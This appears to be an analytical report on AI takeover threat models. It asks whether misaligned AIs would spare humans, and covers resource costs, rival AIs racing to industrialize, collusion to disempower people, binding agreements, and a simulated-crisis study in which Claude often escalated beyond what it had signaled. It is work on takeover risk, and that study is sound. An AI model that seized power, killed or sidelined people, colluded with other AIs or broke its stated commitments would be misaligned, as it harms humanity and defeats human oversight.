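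Other participants gave very different numbers. The commenter who worried about competing causes thought the chance that AIs would spare people out of kindness should be no higher than about 25%, and personally favored a much lower figure. The reader who proposed the AI with 1,000 units of utility per star gave at most 10% to 15% for all sources of a weak motive combined. Multiplying that range by Greenblatt's 80% chance that a motive is enough gives 8% to 12%, compared with Greenblatt's own result of 68%. Christiano could accept a chance of around 50% that an AI would care a little, but not one as low as 10%.

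These figures are all judgments. Nobody has measured how often AIs acquire motives of this size, and no experiment could yet distinguish an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources from one that would give up nothing. Greenblatt's estimate for an AI's own kindness seems to have moved between about 35% and 50% within a single discussion. Another commenter in that discussion said they never knew how seriously to take such percentages and suspected that people didn't know enough to give any.

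Levin disagrees more about how many AIs would care by the right amount than about whether they would care. He argues that an AI would kill billions of people and let the rest survive only if it had a "Goldilocks-level" preference, caring enough to choose a non-lethal way of taking power but not enough to mind that its factories were killing people on that scale. He also expects people to fight back once they see what is happening, in which case the AI would either lose or exterminate them. If an AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

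The range of suitable motives may be wider than Levin suggests. On Greenblatt's figures, an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources could protect people from its industry, while one willing to give up a thousandth, a million times as much, would probably do so despite serious obstacles. But a weak motive would be less useful if people resisted, because the AI would then have to risk losing power to spare them. A one-in-a-million chance of defeat would be a thousand times as bad for it as losing a billionth of its resources.

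## What a weak motive would pay for

An AI willing to give up only a trillionth of its resources for people probably can't leave the Earth undamaged. Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* ranks ways of sparing people by the share of resources they would take. Leaving the Earth undamaged takes the most, at probably less than a billionth, followed by shelters and then uploads, at perhaps a trillionth. An AI could therefore boil the oceans even if it cared enough to save everyone by uploading their minds.

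These losses come almost entirely from delay, so uploading people may save the AI little compared with sheltering them if scanning everyone takes about as long. Greenblatt had earlier guessed that keeping bodies alive would take between one and a thousand times the resources of uploads. One commenter found even a factor of a thousand implausibly small, since a stored mind needs no food, air or descendants. Greenblatt replied that later upkeep hardly matters next to the initial delay, and the commenter came to agree.

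If Greenblatt is right, an AI with enough resources to save everyone as uploads often has enough to save their bodies too. Whether it does then depends mostly on what it cares about.

### What would the AI be trying to help?

Christiano and Soares argued about this in the comments on Soares's 2023 post *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*. Soares claimed in the post that concern for all kinds of beings is a human trait that AIs wouldn't automatically share. Christiano didn't dispute that, but he objected to the suggestion that AIs would care so little about us that they would kill everyone. He wrote that people care a little about real cows getting what those cows want. If people cared only about how cows look, "highly optimized cow-shaped objects" would satisfy them better. He used "kindness" to mean a willingness to help weak beings that already exist get what they want. He thinks humanity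 would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on kindness, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth.

Soares preferred the word "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" had too many other connotations. He agreed that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he thought most of the many ways to satisfy a weaker being's preferences would go badly for us. For example, an AI might grant wishes that only the most careful people could use without ruining themselves. It is also unclear what an AI would do for a baby, since one that gave the baby only what it wanted now might never let it grow up.

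Soares also doubted that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 for all fish to get what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 to help them develop until they understood friendship. He expects that people who met a young alien civilization would also rather teach it friendship than grant its desires. Likewise, an AI might be willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on something like us, but then find that the same resources could get it something it liked better. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says an AI would have to enjoy having humans around more than the "plethora of puppets" it could build from their parts.

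Christiano answered that people trying to help some creatures would normally try something else if they found that the creatures really disliked the help. He thought some utilitarians might carry on regardless, but most people would ask the creatures, learn that they didn't want to be murdered, and not murder them. In his view, helpers usually respect the autonomy of those they help, and can do so without working out what those beings would want if they were wiser.

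Soares replied that he worried more about help people would accept than help they would reject. They might agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He noted that many teenagers have foolish philosophies and that some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. Another commenter asked why the helper couldn't leave the weaker beings alone, since someone afraid of ruining an alien civilization could decline to give it new powers.

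That is a good answer to Soares if the AI will spend enough to leave people alone, but doing so takes more resources than any other option on Greenblatt's list. An AI that will spend only enough for shelters has to move eight billion people and decide who lives with whom and what they may build, and Soares expects it to get those choices wrong. Christiano conceded a related point, that ending up as a stored copy was an important possibility if an AI gave us only a trillionth of its resources. At a billionth, he didn't think people had to die at all.

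The exchange made Soares slightly more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep the people who already exist and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought concern for existing beings might commonly result from whatever process gives an AI its drives. In his view the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand, though he wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude. The people kept in this way would not get what they wanted.

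### One preference among many

Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They say that giving an AI some human values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI with all our values at a low weight might give us a small but good future once it had satisfied its other goals. But an AI that shared everything we value except novelty might make people repeat the same best day forever.

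Suppose an AI cares about "free people getting what they want" as one of its billions of preferences, and spends a billionth of its resources on it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the other preferences to distort this one. People who want to preserve nature would probably get rid of mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and they might give anesthetics to animals that insect larvae are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change some things about it too.

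They list several other ways slight care could go wrong. An AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or it might count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes. Soil holds roughly 50 billion of these tiny worms for every living person. If an AI divided a ten-billionth of its resources equally among individual people and nematodes, humanity's share would eventually be about two stars, which is plenty. But that share would be billions of times too small to offset what the AI would lose by delaying a month at the start, so people would die before they could receive it (own arithmetic).

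Yudkowsky and Soares say these are illustrations, not predictions. The list shows that many kinds of slight care would be bad for us, but not that they are likely. A superintelligence would know that people objected to most of them. The outcome depends on whether its concern for people includes concern for their objections. Christiano thinks this is a normal part of caring about someone, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it is one more thing that could easily be missing.

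Another commenter on *Cosmopolitan values* asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness couldn't also have a trillionth of some crueler human trait, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering. The commenter thought it might be better for a misaligned AI to kill everyone than to act on all its small desires about us. Christiano agreed that an AI might want things for humans that conflict with what humans want. He had argued only against the idea that it wouldn't care either way.

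### Would the concern survive reflection?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that an AI would keep caring about existing people even if it did at first. He compares concern for weak beings with people's earlier concern for the gods in the sky and the spirits that made plants grow. People stopped making sacrifices to the gods because they came to think that the idea of a god didn't describe anything real, not because they had become crueler. Habryka thinks a mind much more capable than ours might come to see ideas like "agent", "preference" and even "existing" as similarly confused.

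He expects something like this to happen to his own values. He thinks that on reflection he would probably give no special weight to the beings who happened to be alive in 2022, compared with those who could exist instead. An AI that kept some concern for humans might direct it at an idealized human. He speculates that for a language model, this might be a mind far better than ours at producing internet text.

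Christiano took this to be mainly a claim about people, and he didn't believe humanity would give up 99% of its kindness toward existing beings if it had long enough to think. Greenblatt agreed. He could imagine deciding on reflection that the resources keeping him alive had a better use, but he would probably still want to keep alive anyone who wanted to live.

Other commenters gave some support to Habryka. One reader of Greenblatt's notes applied the argument about the value of computing power to their own values, and concluded that on reflection they would most prefer a universe without biological humans. Another thought people would probably upload an alien species against its wishes because the benefits would be so large. A third was confident they would still respect weak beings after reflection, but their example, that all bacteria "should go vegan, yet survive", would keep existing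 beings alive while making them live very differently.

Another reply to Habryka was that an AI with any kindness would see where its reflection was leading and steer toward something recognizably kind. He answered that the process needn't horrify the AI. He said many effective altruists have reasoned their way to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, in a way that horrifies him but didn't horrify them. His answer seems right, because an AI that protects its kindness while it reflects will protect whatever it currently takes kindness to be, and that may not include keeping us alive.

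If an AI moved everyone into shelters before it had thought much about its values, the delay would already be over by the time it did. Keeping people alive would then take almost none of its resources, so a much weaker concern for them would be enough. But a superintelligence might finish reflecting on its values before it built the first shelter.

### An AI with a ten-billionth to spend

Suppose an AI will spend up to a ten-billionth of everything it could reach. Besides Greenblatt's three options, it can expand into space and then create a new humanity altered to suit its tastes. I calculated the table from Ord's rate of loss and Greenblatt's estimates of delay. For the Earth, Greenblatt estimates a delay of less than three years and probably less than one, so the table shows both limits.

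| Option | Delay | Share of reachable resources | Share of the AI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth undamaged | 1 to 3 years | 1.8 to 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 180% to 550% |
| Everyone in shelters | 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 15% |
| Everyone as uploads | 2 days to 1 month | 0.1 to 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1% to 15% |
| Altered humans, created later | None | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

The AI can save the Earth only if doing so delays it by less than about seven months. It can easily spare the resources for any of the other options, so its choice among them depends on why it cares.

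An AI that cares about people's wishes can ask them. Most would presumably want the Earth preserved and would choose shelters if that was impossible, although some might prefer to become uploads. The delay for shelters would use 15% of the budget. With 10²¹ stars within reach, the other 85% would eventually come to about ten stars for each person, so the AI could build people a new Earth. But it might act on what it thinks people would want after more thought. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI uploading people because it had decided that it knew better than they did what they would want after a month of thinking.

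If the AI cares only that humans exist, it has no need to save everyone. It could keep 10,000 people in one large shelter and let the others die. The shelter would take about 120 megawatts, by the earlier estimate of 12 kilowatts per person, and would hardly delay the AI. Greenblatt wouldn't call the result extinction, but only one person in 800,000 would survive. The AI might also count humans it had altered as human. If it liked them better, it would have no reason to keep the originals. Another reader suggested that an easily made fake might satisfy the AI, as a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet, and thought that fakes can satisfy many of our own desires.

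An AI could also care about people's welfare without caring whether humans continue to exist. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values* wished chickens well and would spend a large part of their own resources to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. An AI with this attitude toward people might treat them gently but not mind if they died out.

An AI that wants information about us would choose uploads, and it might never run them. It might not even scan everyone, since it could learn most of what it wanted to know from a few thousand people and the contents of the world's libraries. Greenblatt agrees that someone whose upload never runs again is dead. He expects that an AI with uploads would run them if it had any motive to, because running them would take so few resources. But an AI that ran them only to learn something might put them in conditions they would hate.

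If the AI preserves humanity because another civilization might pay for us, its choice of how to do so depends on what the buyer wants. One of Greenblatt's critics argued that storing uploads would be safest, because the AI wouldn't yet know who the buyers were and some might want an untouched copy of humanity more than a living society. On this view, the AI could also rebuild the solar system later for a buyer who wanted that. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that those people considered about as bad as being killed.

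### What counts as death

Some of these disagreements are only about words. Yudkowsky sometimes mentions the possibility that an AI destroys everyone's body, keeps their scans for a billion years, and then sells the scans to aliens who run them. Soares thinks most people would call this death. After talking to Christiano, however, Soares partly accepted that it could be misleading not to mention the possibility. He considered adding a footnote saying that when he says he expects everyone to die, he isn't ruling out that someone might later simulate them.

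Greenblatt defines extinction as an AI takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years. He excludes cases where humanity makes an informed choice to die out or to become something very inhuman. He leaves it to each person to decide on reflection whether becoming an upload is death, but he would count people as dead if an AI rewired their brains without their informed consent to make them approve of it.

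Consent is hard to judge when an AI controls the choices. One commenter imagined an AI that lets people choose between death, a basic life in a shelter, and life as an upload with a standard of living a thousand times higher. Most might choose uploading, but the commenter called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best" and thought that most people, with their current beliefs, would consider uploading closer to death than to survival. Another reader expected many religious people to prefer an ordinary death to being uploaded into an alien zoo.

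The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses a much broader idea of survival. He thinks superintelligent AI could well cause human extinction. But in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he suggests that such an AI might be humanity, or preserve much of what is worth preserving in it, as our "worthy descendants". Someone who accepted that could think humanity had survived even if no humans were left.

Greenblatt says his estimates would hardly change if he counted every upload made without informed consent as a death. He thinks an AI that saved people would often do so because it cared about their preferences, and would then use slightly more resources to keep their bodies alive. But when he later put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%, he said much of his change of view came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

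The commenter who raised the problem of consent was happy to use either definition of death. The two still disagreed about whether anyone who spent resources to save us would want for us what we want for ourselves. The commenter expected aliens to respect our wishes more the way people respect a tree's than the way they respect a dog's.

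## Rival AIs and the cost of going slower

An AI with no rivals would lose about 15 trillionths of the reachable galaxies by waiting a month. An AI with rivals could lose much more, because the rivals would take the galaxies it was too slow to reach.

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that going a couple of days faster gains almost nothing for AIs as a whole, but can give one of them a much larger share. An AI at war with an equal may therefore have to grow as fast as it can, or seize whatever people own. In 2023 he thought such conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, more likely than an AI killing us for our resources simply because it didn't care about us.

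Greenblatt treats competition between AIs as a possible exception to his own argument. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he says a tiny motive to keep people alive wouldn't be enough if AIs were racing to industrialize, couldn't coordinate, and would each lose a substantial fraction of their resources by trying to do so.

### One month behind

Suppose two AIs own equal amounts of industry, which doubles every T months, and one of them stops growing for d months to spare people. When it starts again, its rival is 2^(d/T) times as large. If both then grow at the same rate until they have used everything in reach, the AI that paused ends up with

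share = 1 / (1 + 2^(d/T))

If industry doubles every month, an AI that pauses for a month while an equally large rival keeps growing ends up with a third of their combined industry instead of half. The table shows my calculations for other doubling times.

| Doubling time | Rival's relative size after a month's pause | Final share of the AI that paused | Part of its own share that it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
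| A week | 20 | 4.7% | 91% |
| A month | 2 | 33% | 33% |
| A year | 1.06 | 48.6% | 2.9% |
| Five years | 1.01 | 49.7% | 0.6% |

The total hardly changes, because the rival takes what the slower AI leaves. But with monthly doubling, the slower AI loses a sixth of everything, about 11 billion times what it would lose from the same delay if it were alone. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its own share could pause for only eight thousandths of a second.

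The formula assumes that the AIs divide the universe in proportion to their size. If they fight and the leader takes everything, even a slight delay could leave the slower AI with nothing. Most wars fall somewhere in between. Contest success functions, which the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention, can model these cases. In a common version, a side of size A beats a side of size B with probability A^m / (A^m + B^m), where a larger m makes size more decisive. With m at 10, a month's pause lowers an even chance of winning to 36% if industry doubles every year, and to 0.1% if it doubles every month (own arithmetic).

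Christiano's claim about a couple of days holds only if the contest is decisive or growth is extremely fast. With a proportional split, a two-day lead raises an AI's share from 50% to only 51.1% with monthly doubling, but to 80% with daily doubling.

Faster growth doesn't make it easier for an AI in a race to spare people. An AI that doubles its industry every day loses less time by keeping the Earth cool than one that doubles it every year, but its rival also grows faster. Its final share depends on how many doublings it falls behind. If space industry isn't ready when Earth reaches its heat limit, the AI that spares people falls 6.6 doublings behind and ends up with 1% of the total. If space industry is ready but takes 10% longer to double, that AI falls 0.66 of a doubling behind and gets 39%.

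Shelters would take less. If building them took a week of the AI's whole output and industry doubled every month, the AI would end up with a 46% share. Supplying the shelters with 100 terawatts from then on would take about another 1% of that share, because the AI couldn't use that power to grow.

Rivalry also makes human property worth taking. If people still own half the world's industry and two AIs own a quarter each, an AI that seizes the human half becomes three times as large as its rival. That is a bigger lead than it would get if the rival paused for a month and a half. Burning the biosphere might save a large industry 11 hours, which would gain an AI with a rival about a quarter of a percent of everything in reach, compared with less than a trillionth for an AI without rivals.

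### A prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do, both end up worse off than if neither had. Two AIs that each care a little about people could be in this position. The table assumes monthly doubling, a one-month pause to spare people, and an Earth that becomes unlivable if either AI refuses to pause. Each cell shows the first AI's share.

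| | Second AI pauses | Second AI races |
|---|---|---|
| **First AI pauses** | Half, and people live | A third, and people die |
| **First AI races** | Two thirds, and people die | Half, and people die |

Let w be the value each AI places on human survival, as a share of everything in reach. If the second AI races, the first gets more by racing too, and pausing alone wouldn't save anyone. If the second AI pauses, the first still does better by racing unless w is more than a sixth. Yet both AIs would rather both pause than both race as long as w is more than 7.5 trillionths, which is each AI's half of the loss from both waiting a month.

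So there is a dilemma for any w between 7.5 trillionths and a sixth. The upper limit is 22 billion times the lower limit (own arithmetic). This range covers nearly all the weak motives that Christiano and Greenblatt have in mind, and some of the motives Greenblatt calls large, which start at a thousandth. If industry doubles only once a year, the upper limit falls to 1.4%.

Two indifferent AIs have no dilemma, because neither gains anything by sparing people and racing suits them both.

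*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) separates two reasons why self-interested agents fail to cooperate. They may lack information, which talking can fix, or they may understand the situation perfectly but be unable to trust each other's promises. In the second case, they usually need a commitment device, which restricts what they can do or punishes them for breaking their word. The two AIs have this second problem, because each could know that the other cared about people and still expect it to race.

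### Could AIs make binding agreements?

The AIs wouldn't have to trust each other for a whole month if each watched the other and resumed growing as soon as it saw cheating. If cheating went unnoticed for a day, the honest AI would lose only 1.1% of its share, assuming monthly doubling (own arithmetic).

Cheating would be hard to hide on Earth, where a growing industry gives off heat, but it might be easier to hide in space. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests a company could start a Dyson swarm while claiming to mine asteroids, and turn its thin collectors edge-on so that telescopes on Earth couldn't see them. The author is only about 20% sure that anyone could do this, and doubts it would work for long. One commenter thought the plan needed so much new technology that nobody could keep it secret.

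AIs may also be better than people at making believable promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI that commits to erasing private information, which a person can't do at will. Two rivals could have such an AI inspect both sides' factories without passing on their secrets. The same paper warns that the ability to make commitments also helps with extortion and brinkmanship. For example, an AI could make a believable threat to ruin the Earth unless it gets its way.

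*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't "trample" them if AI gave it overwhelming power. It could send costly signals or give what the paper calls foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that make trampling difficult or impossible afterward. If rivals could inspect its factories, an AI could offer such a guarantee by building only factories that shut down above an agreed level of heat.

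AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a story in which AIs make such an agreement. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have gained control of weapons in several countries but think they have only a 10% chance of taking over. They offer a deal to Elara-3, an AI that is loyal to its American developers. Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth, while Deep-2 gets half of space and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get a quarter each. To enforce the deal, the three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, and have factories make chips that can run nothing else. The AIs expect that making enough of these chips will take nearly a year, and for the first few months governments enforce the deal by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

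Delay does little harm to the AIs in this story because they all wait together, which leaves everyone's share the same.

The story is fiction, and its author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. The AIs in the story also have their own alignment problem, because each must trust a new AI, Consensus-1, with its share of the universe, and they aren't entirely sure they have given it the right goals.

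*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides a little evidence about whether current models keep their word. It had models play the leaders of rival countries in simulated nuclear crises and announce what they would do before they acted. Claude did what it had signaled 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. It went further than it had signaled 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% of the time at the highest levels. The 21 games involved bluffing rather than negotiated treaties, and no inspector could check the moves in advance. But a rival that trusted Claude because of its record at low stakes would have made a serious mistake.

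### Leaving humans out

Even a reliable agreement protects people only if at least one party asks for that protection. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that Soares had assumed a single AI in charge of the world. Another replied that several AIs could agree to split the universe, including whatever they gained from taking apart the biosphere, and "forget to include humanity in negotiations". The first commenter answered that AIs could trade with humans too, and that nobody had explained why AIs would find it easier to coordinate with one another than with us.

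A third participant expected rival AIs to cooperate in disempowering humans even while competing with each other, as colonial powers did. Rivalry between empires could make little difference to the people they conquered. The comparison is reasonable, although colonial powers also allied with local peoples against each other. Humans might likewise be useful allies to an AI as long as they controlled factories or weapons it needed.

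After humans lost that power, they would need an AI to represent their interests, though it wouldn't have to care about them very much. Suppose one AI cares about people, the other is indifferent, and they would otherwise split everything equally. If both delayed by a month, the indifferent AI would lose 7.5 trillionths of everything in reach. The caring AI could make up for this by taking a slightly smaller share. Including its own loss from the delay, it would give up only 30 trillionths of its half (own arithmetic). A weak motive would therefore be enough again if the two AIs could make a binding agreement.

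The indifferent AI might demand more, refusing to slow down until the caring AI offered everything it was willing to give up for human survival. In the AI Futures Project story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 ask for more than their strength would justify because they know that Elara-3 hates the thought of a war that would kill people. Humanity survives but loses three quarters of space. An AI that cared more would be easier to exploit, and if it refused the demand, its rival might carry out the threat.

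If all the AIs are indifferent, an agreement does nothing for people. It might help the AIs avoid a destructive war, but they would still overheat the Earth.

### Would one AI win quickly?

Soares doesn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He thinks he and Christiano differ because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage more easily, which would make any conflict short.

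Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of when this would happen. The first AI prepares an attack as soon as it is able to, and the second AI, which starts later, prepares a defense. The first AI wins if

attack time < lag time + defense time

How long the AIs take to become powerful doesn't matter, as long as both take the same time. Suppose the second AI is 30 days behind, an attack takes 20 days to prepare and a defense takes 10. The first AI can attack on day 20, before the second AI's defense is ready on day 40. But if the first AI pauses for 30 days to spare people, it loses its lead and can't attack until day 50, 10 days after the defense is ready.

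A leader that was a year ahead could accept the same month's delay and still win, so whether an AI can be kind without losing the race depends on its lead. In the AI Futures Project story, the leading American company is only a month ahead of its two main competitors.

As an illustration, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that the lag is probably months while attack and defense take days, which gives at least a 92% chance that one AI wins. They don't offer this as a forecast. The model also assumes that the AIs can't avoid conflict by bargaining, so it can't be used to estimate how likely an agreement is.

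A quick victory by one AI might save people from the heat that rival AIs would produce by racing to grow. Industry on Earth reaches the 3 K limit after about eight doublings. An AI that won before then could slow down without risk of being overtaken, so even a weak motive to spare people might be enough. But the victory itself might kill many people. Christiano thinks weaker AIs might carry out threats to make humans back down, or might find it hard to protect themselves from people without killing them.

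The winner might also kill everyone even if it no longer needed to. In the race ending of AI 2027, an earlier scenario, an AI waits until it has enough robots, kills all humans with a bioweapon and keeps industrializing. Greenblatt commented that by then, killing people made almost no difference to the AI's chances of taking over.

### Does an early lead last?

If the AIs leave Earth before anyone has won, an early lead might grow or fade. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that it would grow. In its model, a Dyson swarm's collecting area increases about 80-fold in four years, so a rival who began four years late would have to spend $40 billion to catch up with someone who invested $500 million at the start. That growth is equivalent to doubling every 7.6 months. At that rate, a month's pause would cut an AI's share from 50% to 47.7% (own arithmetic).

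Collectors close to the Sun also shade any that are farther out, so rivals could race toward closer orbits until their machines got too hot to work. The author expects that an actor with a large enough lead could destroy its rivals' swarms. The author gives about a 70% chance that competition on Earth decides who controls the long-term future, and assigns nearly all the remaining probability to competition around the Sun.

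One commenter doubted that anyone would fall years behind, since every group with the technology would know that it had to start immediately. If they all did, the shares would be more equal, but each AI would also be under more pressure not to pause.

According to the post, defense would probably be easier between stars. Its rough guess is that an attacker would need at least five times the defender's energy, because the defender can rebuild while the attack is still on its way. Once several AIs had well-defended stars, their shares might last for billions of years, and an AI could then be generous without worrying about its rivals. But the decisions that determine whether people on Earth survive would come much earlier, when a lost lead is hardest to regain.

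### Competition that never ends

Competition between AIs can squeeze people out even without a war. Suppose two AIs start out equal, but one grows 1% more slowly because it looks after humans. By the time its rival has doubled 44 times, about enough to grow from today's industry to the Sun's whole output, the slower AI has 42% of their combined resources. If it grows 10% more slowly, it has less than 5% (own arithmetic).

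*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that something like this could happen without any AI trying to seize power. Companies and governments look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As machines become better at these jobs, institutions can grow without looking after people, and those that still look after them may fall behind. The paper adds that people need substantial resources to flourish, so this process could plausibly end in extinction. It says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

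*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. If AI damaged the economy and political institutions badly enough, it might also damage the supply of chips and electricity that its progress depends on. This objection is good while people still run the factories, but weaker after a takeover, when machines could keep them going.

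The pressure from upkeep also fades as an AI grows, if it supports a fixed number of people. A hundred terawatts is five times what the world uses today, but about 2% of industry's power at the heat limit and a negligible fraction of a large swarm's output. The dangerous period is when people take up a noticeable part of an AI's resources and its rivals are still close behind.

### Are people safer with more AIs?

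Having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one cares about people, but also that at least one expands without restraint. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people are safer with many AIs. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing our values, there is a 10% chance that a single winner would share them, whereas about 10% of a large population would take our side. They compare humanity to a small country that gains influence by joining a coalition. But they warn that people could become a "civilian casualty" if the AIs fought for a long time.

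Greenblatt also warns that even if a particular rogue AI wouldn't benefit from a pandemic that killed most people, one of many AIs in different situations might. A commenter on his notes thought the number of AIs hardly mattered, because any AI that wasn't all-powerful would be safer without humans.

The table shows how much depends on whether caring AIs can control the others. It uses two estimates of the chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive: 10% from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, and 85% from Greenblatt. The arithmetic is this report's own, and assumes that whether one AI has this motive is independent of whether the others do.

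| Number of AIs | 10% care: one is enough to save people | 10% care: all must care | 85% care: one is enough to save people | 85% care: all must care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 98% | 72% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 99.99% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 0 | almost 100% | 4% |

The AIs' values would probably be correlated. If developers train them on similar data with similar methods, most may care about humans or most may not, and the number of AIs would then matter less. The AI Futures Project story assumes that more companies would produce a wider variety of AIs, some loyal and some misaligned, and its author is unsure which kind would win.

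The outcome therefore depends on whether the AIs that want people alive can make the others hold back, by force or a binding agreement, before industry overheats the Earth. If they can, having more AIs is better for us, and a weak motive to spare people in just one of them may be enough. Otherwise, each additional AI makes our situation worse, and even an AI with a fairly strong motive to spare us may still race.

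It may be easier to reach an agreement among a few AIs than among many. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is about the danger of superintelligences that obey rival humans. It argues that we could survive if a few governments controlled a handful of them, but not if there were many.

A large group could still restrain a single holdout if the group acted soon enough. Suppose 19 of 20 equal AIs stop growing to protect people, while the last one keeps doubling its industry every month. After one month, the holdout has less than a tenth of all industry, and the others could probably force it to stop. After a little over four months, it has as much industry as the other 19 combined (own arithmetic).
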